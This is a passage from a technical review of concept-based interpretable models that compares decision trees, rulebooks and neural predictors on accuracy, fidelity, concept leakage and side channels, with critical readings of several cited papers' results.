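The tree most clearly outperforms the neural predictor on digit addition without the concepts for 0 and 1, where it scores 5.1 points higher. The size of this lead is uncertain because the neural predictor's score has a standard error of 2.4.

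If all ten digits are equally common and the encoder makes no mistakes, the best possible accuracy on this task is 82%. In 64% of pairs, neither digit is 0 or 1, and the concepts determine the sum. In 32%, one digit is 0 or 1, so two sums are equally likely and a guess is right half the time. In the remaining 4%, both digits are 0 or 1, and guessing a sum of 1 is also right half the time. These cases contribute 64, 16 and 2 percentage points. The tree scores 77.6%, fairly close to the limit, while the neural predictor scores 72.5%, well below it.

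So a neural predictor does not always use all the information in the concepts, and when it doesn't, the split attributes some of the predictor's error to the concepts. On Morpho-MNIST, the tree leads the neural predictor by 0.9 points. That predictor is an entropy-based network, whose first layer pushes it to rely on few concepts, and an ordinary network might have done better.

### Linear, boosted and rule-based predictors

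Debot and colleagues tested five more models on their six tasks. Boosted trees are a long series of trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They are usually accurate, but there are too many trees to read.

| Model | Digit addition | Digit addition without 0 and 1 | Colored digits | CelebA | CUB (AUC) | CEBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
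| Boosted trees | 96.7 | 76.5 | 99.4 | 50.4 | 63.0 | 83.8 |
| Concept Embedding Model | 92.4 | 92.9 | 99.3 | 65.4 | 57.0 | 83.3 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.7 | 92.2 | 99.0 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 67.3 |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | 97.3 | 94.7 | 99.1 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 85.1 |

The linear predictor scores zero on digit addition because of how its output is structured. It takes 20 concepts, ten for each digit, and has a separate yes-or-no output for each of the 19 sums from 0 to 18. The output for a sum of 1 must be "yes" for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 but "no" for 0 + 0 and 1 + 1. As with XOR, no set of weights can do this, because the two "yes" pairs use the same concepts in total as the two "no" pairs. Every sum from 1 to 17 has this problem.

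Only the sums 0 and 18 each come from a single pair of digits, so a linear predictor could get about 2% of cases right. A score of exactly zero suggests that the trained model predicted "no" for all 19 sums on every input. Those predictions are right for 18 of the 19 sums, but subset accuracy counts a case as correct only when all 19 are right.

A linear predictor that picked the highest of 19 scores could solve the task perfectly. It could give each candidate sum s the score 2s × (first digit + second digit) − s², which is linear in the concepts and highest at the true sum. For 3 + 4, the candidate 7 scores 49, while 6 and 8 both score 48. The zero result is therefore due as much to the use of separate yes-or-no questions as to the linear form. The linear predictor's 45.2 on CEBaB also means little, because its results varied so much between runs that the standard error is 29.9.

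On CelebA, the linear, neural, single-tree and boosted-tree predictors all score between 49.0 and 50.4. Since such different functions do about equally well, the limiting factor is almost certainly the hard concepts they all share.

On CUB, by contrast, boosted trees score 63.0, far above the neural predictor. Using them as the reference instead would reduce the loss from the concepts to 1.1 points and increase the loss from the rule form to 11.1, reversing their order in the table of losses. But Debot and colleagues gave positive examples 200 times the normal weight when training the boosted trees, because each species is rare, and they mention no such weight for the single tree. Some of the 11 points may come from this difference in training rather than from the limits of a single tree.

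### What the rulebook's scores include

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which selects rules from a learned rulebook, beats the single tree on every task except colored digits. On CelebA it leads by almost 14 points. On digit addition without the concepts for 0 and 1, it scores 94.7%, above the maximum of about 82% for models that use only the remaining concepts. The extra information must come through the selector, which on this task takes an embedding of the images as input. The Concept Embedding Model and the Deep Concept Reasoner, which also use embeddings, exceed that maximum too.

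Debot and colleagues isolated the selector's contribution in a small experiment. They trained a decision tree on one CEBaB label and six concepts, then put its rules for that label into a rulebook. A model using only these rules and a trained selector was more accurate than the tree. Letting the model learn 15 more rules raised its accuracy further. In a related test, the number of rules in the rulebook made little difference to accuracy, as one would expect if much of the accuracy comes from the selector.

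For both CEBaB labels, the learned rulebooks contain a rule with no conditions and at least one rule that requires the food to be good, bad and unknown at once, so the selector can give any review any answer. When Debot and colleagues gradually reduced the number of CelebA concepts, the rulebook's accuracy stayed high even with a single concept, while the accuracy of predictors limited to the concepts fell sharply.

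Full digit addition is a fairer test of the rules, because Debot and colleagues gave the selector only the concept estimates in that experiment. The rulebook scored 97.3 and the neural predictor 97.4, so choosing among readable rules lost essentially no accuracy, at least on this task, though the selector was still a neural network.

### Two sets of results for the Deep Concept Reasoner

The Deep Concept Reasoner generates a new rule for each input. In its original paper, *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, it improved on decision trees and logistic regression by up to about 25% in AUC. When Debot and colleagues reran it a year later, it scored 14 points below the decision tree on CelebA and 16 points below it on CEBaB, and did no better than guessing on CUB.

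The two papers tested different things. The largest gains in the original paper came on two tasks where the concepts' truth values lack information that the embeddings contain. One is an artificial task in which the concepts record roughly which way each of two arrows points, and the label is whether the arrows point in a similar direction. The other uses CelebA, with the three most common attributes as concepts in training and the third, fourth and fifth most common in testing.

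A tree had been trained on only one of those concepts. Its inputs for the two missing concepts were set to zero, and it couldn't use the two new ones, so it performed almost at random. The Deep Concept Reasoner can accept new concepts without retraining, which is an advantage if the list of concepts changes, but this isn't evidence that generated rules are more accurate than a tree over the same concepts. Trees and logistic regression also improved in most cases when they were given the embeddings, though nobody could then read what these models tested.

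Debot and colleagues kept the same concepts for training and testing, and scored CelebA by subset accuracy over three labels instead of AUC. They computed a rule's truth value by multiplying its literals, whereas the original version takes the smallest literal. They also set the parameter that controls rule length to 10, down from 100 in the original experiments. Under the published formula, even a value of 10 makes all 112 bird concepts fully relevant if they get equal scores.

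Multiplying that many values may explain the score on CUB. If each of the 112 literals has a truth value of 0.95, their product is 0.003, so the model would predict "no" for every species. The AUC was exactly 50.0 in all three runs, which is consistent with a model that gives the same output for every bird.

Digit addition gives the closest comparison. The original paper reports an accuracy of 97.4% without concept labels, against 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that received the correct rules in advance. The rerun scored 90.7% even though it had concept labels. The drop of nearly seven points suggests that the model is sensitive to how developers configure it, so neither set of results establishes how accurate the design can be.

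### How large the trees and rulebooks were

None of the scores above show how accurate a tree is when it is small enough to read in full. Debot and colleagues tried every maximum depth from one up to the number of concepts, which allows paths of up to 112 tests for CUB, and kept the tree with the best validation accuracy. For CUB and colored digits they had no validation data, so they used training accuracy, which favors deep trees. They don't report the depths of the trees they kept.

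A single decision tree that gets every digit sum right needs at least 100 leaves, one for each pair of digits. A leaf that covers two different pairs with the same sum, such as 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, must also cover 3 + 3 and 4 + 4, which have different sums. A score of 96.7% is impressive, but the tree that achieves it is closer to a lookup table than to a short explanation.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo limited the size of their trees by setting a minimum number of training cases per leaf: 150 for Morpho-MNIST, 30 for MIMIC and 1 for CUB. A minimum of 1 doesn't restrict the tree, yet the CUB tree was still 9.6 points behind the neural predictor. On Morpho-MNIST, they also varied the minimum for a version of the tree that uses probabilities in some leaves. Letting this tree grow from 147 nodes, which is already a lot to read, to 795 raised its accuracy by 5.5 points, from 49.6% to 55.1%.

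The rulebooks have few rules, but they can be very long. Debot and colleagues allowed at most 3 rules per label for CUB, 5 for CelebA, 15 for CEBaB and 20 for digit addition. One learned rule for the Sooty Albatross requires 19 concepts to be present and the other 93 to be absent, so a reader would have to check all 112 concepts to confirm it.

### Sums of trees and arithmetic expressions

More recent work looks for forms that are less fragile than one tree or one long conjunction. Shen and colleagues trained sums of small trees in 2025 to imitate existing task predictors, and compared the two on four datasets:

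| Dataset | Original predictor | Sum of small trees | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (accuracy) | 79.8, linear | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| TravelingBirds (accuracy) | 51.8, linear | 47.9 | 47.7 |
| AGNews (accuracy) | 89.6, neural | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| CEBaB (R²) | 0.868, neural | 0.871 | 0.877 |

TravelingBirds is CUB with the photo backgrounds changed. AGNews contains news articles labeled by topic. For CEBaB, the models predict a star rating, and R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for.

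On the two text datasets, the trees lost less than one point of accuracy or none, even though the original predictor was a neural network. The gap is 3.9 points on both bird datasets, but the original predictor there was linear, so the figures don't measure a loss relative to a neural predictor. The trees also used yes-or-no concepts, while the original predictor used soft ones. Boosted trees, which are much larger, lost almost exactly as much as the small trees. This suggests that converting the concepts to yes or no may account for more of the gap than limiting the trees' size. Shen and colleagues don't compare against a black box, so their results can't show how much accuracy is lost by predicting from concepts.

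In 2026, De Santis and colleagues replaced logic rules with short arithmetic expressions and reported that these were up to 65% more accurate than Boolean rules when there were many concepts. The natural explanation is that long conjunctions are fragile. For classification, they searched only for expressions that use addition, subtraction and multiplication.

De Santis and colleagues also report matching the accuracy of black boxes, but where concepts are missing, part of this accuracy has to come from the selector, as it does for the rulebook. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than their experimental results. They prove that a mixture of M linear expressions over n concepts can approximate any smooth function with an error of at most a constant divided by M^(2/n). With ten concepts, halving this error bound takes 32 times as many expressions.

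### Trees that explain part of the data

Schwartz and colleagues reported in 2026 that a tree limited to eight levels matches a concept bottleneck model on CUB. The tree labels and explains 57% of the cases, and a black box labels the rest. The result covers all 200 species and 112 concepts and, unlike the earlier comparisons, has a firm limit on path length.

The tree was at a disadvantage because it received hard concepts, while the model it matched passed soft concepts to a neural network with about 60,000 parameters. The black box that took over the difficult birds was an image network with 22.2 million parameters. Schwartz and colleagues trained separate networks to detect the concepts and to label the birds directly, so the answer for a deferred bird doesn't depend on the concepts.

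The 57% includes birds that the tree labels wrongly. The overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = 0.57 × (tree's accuracy on its own birds) + 0.43 × (black box's accuracy on deferred birds)

Suppose the combined accuracy is 75% and the black box gets 80% of the deferred birds right. The tree then needs to get only 71% of the rest right, and those may be the easier birds. So we can't infer from this result how accurate the tree would be if it labeled every bird. The combined accuracy also matches that of a concept bottleneck model, which is usually less accurate than a black box on CUB.

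On ordinary data such as medical and credit records, having to explain more cases lowered accuracy only a little. Schwartz and colleagues averaged results over 15 datasets and found that the simplest method, CART-and-convert with the Gini measure, was 85.4% accurate when it had to explain at least a quarter of the training cases, 85.1% for at least half, and 83.9% for at least three quarters.

Schwartz and colleagues also compared trees with rule lists, which try their rules in a fixed order and defer any case that no rule covers. An earlier study had favored rule lists, but it tested each method at only one level of deferral. They varied the level on 13 datasets and compared the two methods at points where both explained the same share of cases. Trees were ahead by 0.6 to 1.0 points on average, but that lead came from small datasets with wide margins of error. On the four largest datasets,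 with more than 10,000 cases each, the difference was never more than 0.4 points. When both methods can defer, a developer can therefore choose between them mainly by which is easier to read.

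## Measurements of information the rules leave out

Accuracy measures how often a model is right, but not whether the rules a person reads account for its predictions. Low fidelity, leakage and side channels can each leave part of a prediction unexplained. Each needs its own measurement, because a model can score perfectly on one and badly on another.

### Formulas that don't match the model

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a formula and the model give the same label. Explanation accuracy is the share of cases that a person would label correctly by following the formula alone. In the earlier table of 100 fruits, the formula "yellow and not round" missed three fruits that the network classified as bananas, so its fidelity was 97%. A formula that matched all of a network's labels, including the wrong ones, would have perfect fidelity, but its explanation accuracy would be no higher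 than the network's accuracy.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo measured both for the entropy-based network, which computes labels with neural arithmetic and describes them with extracted formulas. They compared it with a decision tree given the same concept probabilities. For CUB, they used the reduced list of 45 concepts.

| Dataset | Predictor | Accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
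| CUB | Entropy-based network | 65.2 | 42.4 | 46.9 |
| CUB | Decision tree | 55.6 | 55.6 | 100 |
| MIMIC | Entropy-based network | 83.3 | 68.9 | 56.1 |
| MIMIC | Decision tree | 83.1 | 83.1 | 100 |
| Morpho-MNIST | Entropy-based network | 52.3 | 25.0 | 77.8 |
| Morpho-MNIST | Decision tree | 48.4 | 48.4 | 100 |

On CUB, the network is almost 10 points more accurate than the tree, but a person who followed its formulas would be 13 points less accurate than one who followed the tree. For more than half of the photographs, the formulas don't give the network's answer. The MIMIC result is also poor, because that task has only two labels and a coin flip would match the network half the time. The network's original paper reported almost perfect fidelity on most tasks. Ragkousis and Parbhoo attribute the difference to the incomplete concepts they used. When the concepts cannot separate two species,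 the formulas lack the conditions to tell them apart, and one photograph can satisfy the formulas of several species.

The figures for Morpho-MNIST cannot all be percentages of digits. If the network is right on 52.3% of digits and the formulas differ from it on 22.2%, the formulas must be right on at least 30.1%, but the reported figure is 25.0%. The original paper averaged an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, over the labels. If Ragkousis and Parbhoo did the same, that could explain the mismatch, and small differences between the columns would mean little.

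The trees in the table have perfect fidelity by construction, but their splits test probabilities, such as "breast pattern solid above 0.7". A tree that used yes-or-no values scored only 46.5% on CUB, four points above the network's formulas. The other nine points of the trees' lead over the formulas come from the exact values of the probabilities, and a fidelity of 100% does not show what information those values contain.

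### Probabilities that carry extra signal

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate the problem with an example in which the only concepts are "fur" and "tail", and cats and dogs have both. The encoder gives cats 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and dogs 0.90 for fur and 0.95 for tail. Rounded to yes or no, the values are the same for both animals, so a predictor can only guess. With the exact values, a tree can separate them perfectly using one test, "fur above 0.92". Cats and dogs are equally furry in this example, but a reader would think the rule distinguishes them by their fur.

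The rule also fails when someone corrects the fur value. If a person confirms that a dog has fur and sets the value to 1, the dog passes the test and the rule classifies it as a cat. Although the correction is accurate, it erases the information in the original value that distinguished the dog from a cat.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as the information about the label y that soft concepts add to hard ones:

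leakage = I(y; soft | hard) = H(y | hard) − H(y | soft, hard)

H is the entropy that remains once the values after the bar are known. If cats and dogs are equally common, the hard concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the soft ones leave none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that a unit that predicts a concept well may still encode other information. Ordinary training does not prevent this, and joint training even rewards the encoder for adding such information, because it reduces the label error.

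In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays through only one of ten clinical measurements. With the tenth measurement, the jointly trained model had a root mean square error of 0.44 grades, while a predictor given the measurement's true value had an error of 0.80. The joint model with all ten measurements reached 0.42, so the single value carried almost all the information the full model could use. When the encoder was trained without the arthritis grades, the error was 0.75 or 0.79, close to the error with the true value.

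Separate training does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed all fours and fives from the data. The true value of both concepts was then "no" for every image, so a model given those values could do no better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. They trained the encoder without odd or even labels, froze it, and trained a second network on the concept probabilities it produced. The second network classified 69% of the digits correctly.

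The reason is that the encoder's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a four than others, so the probability roughly indicates where an image lies among all the images. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured much of this information, and that larger sets of these concepts captured more.

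In another of their experiments, the label was "yes" when at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had only two of the concepts. The true values of those two allow an AUC of at most 0.875, yet a jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75 (chance is 0.5). Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat this leakage between concepts separately from leakage about the label. Because of leakage between concepts, a literal in a rule may partly test a concept other than the one it names.

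Hard concepts block most of these signals, but the encoder's mistakes can still carry information. If the encoder misses "round" mainly in pears, "not round" becomes evidence for a pear even when the pear is round. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts revealed more about the handwritten digits than expected. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also reports that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones.

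When the concepts are complete, a model may not need leakage to be accurate. On CUB with all 112 concepts, Havasi and colleagues trained a soft model jointly with a very low weight on the concepts. It classified the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got all the concepts right in only 0.1%. They also built a hard model whose encoder predicts the concepts one at a time, each based on the earlier ones. It got the species right in 81.7% of photographs and every concept right in 81.4%. The hard model's two figures may be so close because all birds of a species share the same concept values in this dataset, so an encoder that recognizes the species can predict them all.

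### Which leaves need the probabilities

To find out where leakage occurs, Ragkousis and Parbhoo build a mixed tree, which uses probabilities only at the ends of paths:

1. Train the encoder and calibrate its probabilities. Separately, grow a tree on the true yes-or-no concept values, with a minimum number of training cases per leaf.
2. Take the training cases at one leaf. For every concept on the path to that leaf, replace the yes-or-no value with the encoder's probability. Leave the other concepts as they are.
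3. Try to grow a subtree from these cases, with the same minimum per leaf. If it finds a useful split, attach it to the leaf.
4. Repeat this for every leaf.

All the cases at a leaf have the same yes-or-no values for the concepts on its path, so those values cannot divide the group further. If a split on the concepts' probabilities does divide it, the probabilities must contain information that the yes-or-no values leave out. The information gain of that split estimates this leakage.

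The two woodpeckers from the earlier example reach the same leaf of the hard tree, so the tree must give both the majority label. Suppose the leaf holds 30 birds of each species, and the test "solid breast pattern above 0.7" sends 27 Red-headed and 3 Red-bellied Woodpeckers one way and the rest the other way. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469, so the estimated leakage is 0.531 bits. A reader can see which part of the path depends on plain concepts and which part depends on the encoder's confidence, and can choose to stop at the original leaf.

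Ragkousis and Parbhoo report the accuracy of each path for a small version of Morpho-MNIST with the digits 6, 8 and 9. The hard tree has 15 paths, and the method extended three of them. Path 14 improved the most. Splitting it on the probability that the digit's length is "large" raised the path's accuracy from 44.9% to 57.7%, with an information gain of 0.230 bits. The other two extended paths improved by about one and four points.

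The reported drop in path 11's accuracy from 99.3% to 52.6% is probably a misprint. The method added no split to that path, so its accuracy could not have changed. The same column also has 52.57 for path 9, and the column for the jointly trained encoder still has 99.29 for path 11.

With the jointly trained encoder, the method extended six paths, with much larger gains. Accuracy on path 14 rose to 80.7%, with an information gain of 0.968 bits. Three equally common digits have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so a single threshold on "length" gave a large part of the information needed to identify the digit. On the full Morpho-MNIST data, joint training with a low weight on the concepts raised the mixed tree's accuracy to 83.2%, compared with 47.2% for the hard tree. Both trees have perfect fidelity. The encoder's concept accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.4%.

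Confining leakage to the leaves also limits its benefits. On CUB, the mixed tree with a separately trained encoder scored 47.4%, only 0.9 points above the hard tree. The tree that used probabilities throughout scored 9.1 points above the hard tree.

The gain is a rough estimate of leakage. If the program picks the best of many thresholds and then measures the gain on the same cases, small leaves will show some leakage by chance. On the MIMIC hospital data, the results depended heavily on the minimum leaf size. With at least 150 patients per leaf, the method found one split on a probability: patients were more likely to survive if the encoder was more than 80% confident that their kidney problems were moderate. With a minimum of 70 or 50, it found none. With 30, it found two splits that make little sense, including one where patients were more likely to survive if the encoder was more than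 90% confident that their kidney problems were severe. Ragkousis and Parbhoo see this as a sign of noisy concept labels, though chance is another possible cause. In either case, a doctor could spot the odd rule because it appears separately at the end of a path.

### Turning off the side channel

Mixed trees don't help with models in which a neural network passes information to the task predictor without going through the concepts. Debot and Marra describe all such models as three functions. The first predicts the concepts c from the input, the second computes a side channel z from it, and the third, the task predictor, combines c and z into a label.

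In the Deep Concept Reasoner, z is the rule generated for the input, and in the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, it is the selector's choice from the rulebook. Both models therefore have a side channel, even though a person can read the rule each one applies.

To measure how much a model depends on z, Debot and Marra run it twice. In default mode, it works as usual. In bottleneck mode, they replace z with something that does not depend on the input, so that only the concepts can affect the label. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two modes agree:

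score = (number of inputs with the same prediction in both modes) / (number of inputs)

In bottleneck mode, the rulebook model applies all the rules at once and predicts the label if any of them holds. For example, there might be two apple rules, "red and round" and "not red and round", and a test set of 40 apples, 15 tomatoes and 45 bananas. In default mode, the selector can reject a tomato by choosing the second rule, which the tomato fails because it is red. In bottleneck mode, the tomato satisfies the first rule and counts as an apple. If the modes agree on everything else, the score is 85%, even though the concepts and rules don't account for the prediction on any of the tomatoes.

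The score also needs a baseline, because two unrelated predictors that each answer "no" 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of inputs by chance. Debot and Marra reduce chance agreement on digit addition by requiring all the outputs for an input to match.

A score measured on a limited test set is itself uncertain. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the measured score is off by ε or more on n cases:

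probability ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 cases, setting the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) = 0.043. A score of 60% therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%, not the 58% to 62% they state. The inequality requires about 4,600 cases for a margin of 2 points. The usual normal approximation gives a smaller margin, but it is still 3 points for 1,000 cases.

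Developers can also train a model to depend less on its side channel by subtracting a penalty from the training objective. The penalty is the distance between the probabilities that the two modes produce, multiplied by a weight β. A higher β makes the modes agree more often but usually lowers accuracy.

Debot and Marra tested five models on CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete, and on digit addition, where they are complete. All received hard concepts. Without the penalty, every model had a low score, including those that could have solved digit addition from the concepts alone. With the penalty, the models differed on digit addition:

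| Model | Task predictor | Side channel | Digit addition with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Residual Model | Neural network | A vector computed from the input | Accurate without the side channel |
| Concept Embedding Model | Neural network | Two vectors per concept | Accurate without the side channel |
| Linear Residual Model | Weighted sum | Extra neurons | Either accurate or independent of the side channel |
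| Deep Concept Reasoner | One generated rule | The rule | Either accurate or independent of the side channel |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | Fixed rulebook | The choice of rule | Either accurate or independent, until the rules came from a tree |

As with XOR, models limited to a weighted sum or a single conjunctive rule need the side channel here, even though the concepts determine the answer. A rulebook with enough rules can express the answer, but the Concept-based Memory Reasoner did not learn suitable ones. Debot and Marra then added rules from decision trees trained on the true concepts to the rulebook and let the model learn three more. This version came close to perfect on both accuracy and independence, so the earlier failure came from how the model learned its rules.

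On CelebA, the penalty lowered the linear model's best score only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. It shifted many of the largest weights for the label "young" from unnamed neurons to concepts such as gray hair. Correcting concepts also had more effect in models trained with the penalty.

Havasi and colleagues had earlier proposed a completeness score, which estimates how much of the information about the label the concepts contain. Debot and Marra object that a model can get a perfect score while ignoring its concepts. For example, the linear layer described earlier copies its answer from an unnamed neuron, but its concepts count as complete if they also contain that neuron's information. Debot and Marra's own score would detect this, but not leakage within the concept values, because both modes receive the same values. A tree on soft concepts has no side channel, so it scores 100% regardless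 of what information its probabilities contain.

### A defense of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists in real applications are almost always incomplete, so a model limited to them will be inaccurate, and users want accuracy. The label predictor should therefore have access to information the concepts miss, as long as people can still correct the concepts.

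Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra part of the representation to contain all the information about the label in the input that is missing from the concepts. Localization requires the information about each concept to stay in the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects that concept. To encourage both, the training loss also includes the model's label error when every concept is set to its true value.

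The main experiment uses CUB with only 22 concepts. The leaky model has these 22 values plus 500 free units that can hold anything. It reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a model trained to avoid leakage, and predicted the concepts almost as well. It also responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and non-leaky models had 4.31 of the five in common. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a leaky model without the extra training term shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one.

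These results refute the general claim that leakage stops corrections from working. But the two conditions do not make corrections safe. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that a true correction can increase the squared error by any amount, even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

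Changing a concept while the free units stay the same can cause a wrong prediction. Suppose the encoder often misses "round" in tomatoes, and the predictor has learned to predict "tomato" when "round" is absent and a certain free unit is active. Correcting "round" creates a combination that was rare in training, and the predictor may now predict "apple".

People usually correct only a few concepts, so Verghese and colleagues tested partial corrections on CUB, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. The training term from the defense worked when they corrected all 50 concepts. But in 91.2% of the correction sequences, the average error at some point rose above its level before any correction. A new penalty on such increases reduced that share to 51.4%. The increases were small. The worst one averaged 0.0054 on their error scale with the original term and 0.0004 with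 the new penalty. But these are averages over many photographs, so the effect on a particular bird could be larger. The problem was worse for lists that left out more of the information about the species, which is when leakage is necessary, according to the defense.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* reports that when inputs differ from the training data, corrections fail to improve the accuracy of leading concept models as they should. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can make corrections unreliable on such inputs and can help models learn misleading shortcuts, but regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

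### What a reader of the rule can rely on

The defense is persuasive for someone who mainly wants the right label, because a gain of 26 points is large and a partial explanation may be all that person needs. It is less persuasive for someone who has to rely on the rule itself, such as a reviewer who must use it to justify a decision or must exclude certain errors in advance.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model can fully explain its predictions if the concepts are incomplete, whether it leaks or not. But explaining a model's prediction is different from explaining the true label. Suppose a tree on hard concepts labels every red, round fruit an apple. It gets tomatoes wrong because the concepts don't distinguish them from apples. But "red and round" is still the complete reason the tree predicted "apple", given those concept values. A reader can predict the same output for the next tomato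 and see what is wrong with the rule. In a leaky model, the same literals may lead to "apple" for one fruit and "tomato" for another, and the reader cannot tell why.

Comparing the five largest weights doesn't settle this either. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1, five concepts have a weight of 2 each, and 500 free units have a weight of 0.1 each. The concepts can then contribute at most 10 points to a score and the free units 50, yet the five largest weights would look reasonable. The leaky model is also 26 points more accurate, so on at least a quarter of the photographs it must be right where the non-leaky model is wrong. Holding the 500 units constant, as in bottleneck mode, would test more directly how far the named concepts account for the leaky model's labels.

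Even with hard concepts, correcting a mistake can make the prediction worse, and critics of leakage claim too much if they suggest otherwise. Suppose the encoder gets two concepts wrong for a bird, but together the mistakes happen to lead to the right leaf of the tree. Correcting only one can then send the bird to the wrong leaf, with no leakage involved. The hard tree's advantage is that the reader can trace the new label to the corrected values and the path through the tree.

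Leakage can still help developers improve the concept list. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that when soft concepts predict the label better than hard ones, the list may need new or more precise concepts. For the woodpecker split, developers could add "orange dots on the breast" and train the encoder to detect it, so that the tree can test for the dots by name instead of using the encoder's confidence in a solid pattern. This requires someone to recognize which feature the probability reflects, which is much harder for a hospital record than for a photograph of a bird.

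## Tests against known rules and stated requirements

A rule can match the model's output, use clean concept values, and still be wrong for the task. Researchers who wrote the rules for an artificial task can compare them with the rules a model learns. When people don't know the correct rules, they can still state a requirement, such as "never answer 'apple' when 'blue' is present", and check whether the predictor meets it.

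### Recovering known rules

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* tests the Deep Concept Reasoner, which generates a new rule for each input, on three tasks with known rules: XOR, "trigonometry" and digit addition. The trigonometry task has three concepts, which must all be present for one label and all absent for the other. The generated rules in the paper match the correct ones. For a sum of 17, for example, they are "left digit 9 and right digit 8" and "left digit 8 and right digit 9".

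The paper's error rates for these rules, 0.02% or lower, measure how often a rule converted to yes-or-no logic gives a different label from the fuzzy version that the model evaluated. This is a test of fidelity, not of whether the rule is correct. The model's 97.4% accuracy on digit addition, about the same as that of systems given the correct rules, is better evidence of correctness. But that experiment used no concept labels, so nothing in training tied a unit to a particular digit. Someone has to work out which unit stands for which digit before comparing the rules with arithmetic.

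Reading the rules can also help explain errors. In one XOR case, both concepts were absent and the model correctly applied the rule for label 0, but the label in the dataset was 1. The paper attributes this to a mistake in the data, though an encoder error on one of the concepts would look the same. In four trigonometry cases, encoder errors produced combinations such as "absent, present, present", which neither correct rule covers, and the model generated new, incorrect rules to fit them. A model that produces correct rules on clean inputs can therefore still produce incorrect ones when the encoder makes a mistake.

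The Concept-based Memory Reasoner can't produce made-up rules this way because it selects from a fixed rulebook. Debot and colleagues report that it found all the correct rules in every run, for digit addition and for deciding whether a colored digit is even or odd. In the second task, it learned that color is irrelevant.

The result of this test depends on which rule counts as correct. For digit addition, Debot and colleagues count a rule as correct only if it mentions all 20 concepts, so the rule for 3 + 4 requires two digits to be present and the other 18 to be absent. A rule with two literals would give the same labels, since each image shows only one digit. But they wanted long rules that describe a typical case, and their training objective favors such rules.

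Debot and colleagues also tested whether people can repair a rulebook. They made the rulebook for digit addition too small to hold all the correct rules, and the model learned incorrect ones. Partway through training, they added some correct rules by hand, such as 3 + 5 for a sum of 8, and 8 + 1 and 0 + 9 for a sum of 9. The model learned to select the new rules where they applied. Its own rules also changed and were correct by the end of every run, such as 4 + 4 for a sum of 8, and 1 + 8 and 2 + 7 for a sum of 9.

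An expert can also edit a learned rule, for example by preventing a concept from having a positive role or forcing it to be irrelevant. Debot and colleagues suggest using this to remove biases. But their repair experiment used rules known to be correct, and real experts will sometimes add wrong ones.

### When the concepts get worse

Small artificial tasks favor rule learners. Digit addition has only 100 combinations of digits, and the 60,000 training images in MNIST make 30,000 pairs, so each combination can appear in training about 300 times. The concepts determine the label, the encoder makes few mistakes, and the correct answer is a set of conjunctive rules, the only form these models can learn. In real tasks, concept lists have gaps and concept labels contain mistakes.

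In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built artificial benchmarks that let researchers introduce such problems one at a time. In one, models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, and a known rule about body parts determines each robot's type. The team tested a standard concept bottleneck model and three variants, but no trees or rule sets. The results are still relevant to rules because they show what a predictor can do with each list of concepts.

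| Concepts | Accuracy with estimated values | Accuracy with true values |
|---|---|---|
| Those used in the correct rule | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| Those people would list from a sample of robots | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| The same list, with training values from an AI model | 71.9 | 53.6 |

These figures are for the standard model. A black-box model scored 88%, so the concept model beat it only when it had the right concepts and corrected values.

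The correct rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but the second list instead has a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in the sample. Four other shapes appear on 40% of the test robots. For these robots, all six concepts are absent, and nothing indicates whether the feet are pointy. Even with every concept corrected, the model labeled only 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the others. A tree or rule set would have the same problem, since it would receive the same values.

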